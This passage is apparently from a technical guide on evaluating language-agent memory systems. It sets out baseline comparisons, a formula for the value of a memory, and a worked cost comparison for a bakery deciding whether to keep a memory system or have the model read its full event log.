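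Timeouts and failed searches should be counted separately. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) reports accuracy both for runs without these failures and for all runs, so server problems are not mistaken for memory problems. The cost per task should include writing and consolidating memories as well as answering.

The comparisons then have different uses:

| Comparison | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| No memory, against the right results | Frequent success on tasks about the past means that the prompt gives the answer away or that guessing works |
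| Memory system, against no memory | The total gain from memory |
| Memory system, against the full log | Whether choosing records works better than reading everything |
| Memory system, against the correct records | What the agent loses through failures to write, keep or find |
| Full log, against the correct records | How much irrelevant text distracts the model |
| Correct records, against the right results | Failures to use a record, which a better store may not fix |

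### When to remove the memory system

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, define the value of a memory as the loss it prevents compared with an empty one:

$$V_\pi(M) = R(\pi, \varnothing) - R(\pi, M).$$

Here $R$ is the average loss from the agent's mistakes, $\pi$ is the way it makes decisions, $M$ is the memory and $\varnothing$ is an empty memory. The value can be zero even if the memory contains useful facts. In one of their examples, an agent needs two facts for a plan and has stored one. Using that fact well would reduce the average loss from 3/8 to 1/4, but this agent uses a default plan whenever either fact is missing, so it gains nothing. The value is negative if outdated records do harm, as they did in the tests of TEPA.

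A bakery should remove the memory system if it does no better than an empty memory on tasks about the past, or if it makes other tasks worse and a repair doesn't help. It should also remove the system if reading the full log works as well at a price the owner can accept. Let $p_M$ and $p_L$ be the success rates with the memory system and with the full log, $c_M$ and $c_L$ the costs per session, and $v$ the value of getting an order right. The memory system is worth keeping only if

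$$v\,(p_M - p_L) > c_M - c_L.$$

Suppose each weekly session adds 3,000 tokens to the log and a million input tokens cost $1. After a year, reading the whole log costs about 16 cents a session, while retrieving 7,000 tokens costs less than one cent, so the memory system saves about 15 cents a week. If it is also two percentage points less reliable and a wrong order costs the bakery $50, its additional mistakes cost an average of $1 a week. The owner would do better to keep the event log and let the model read all of it. This could change when the log approaches the size of the context window, so the bakery should repeat the test then.
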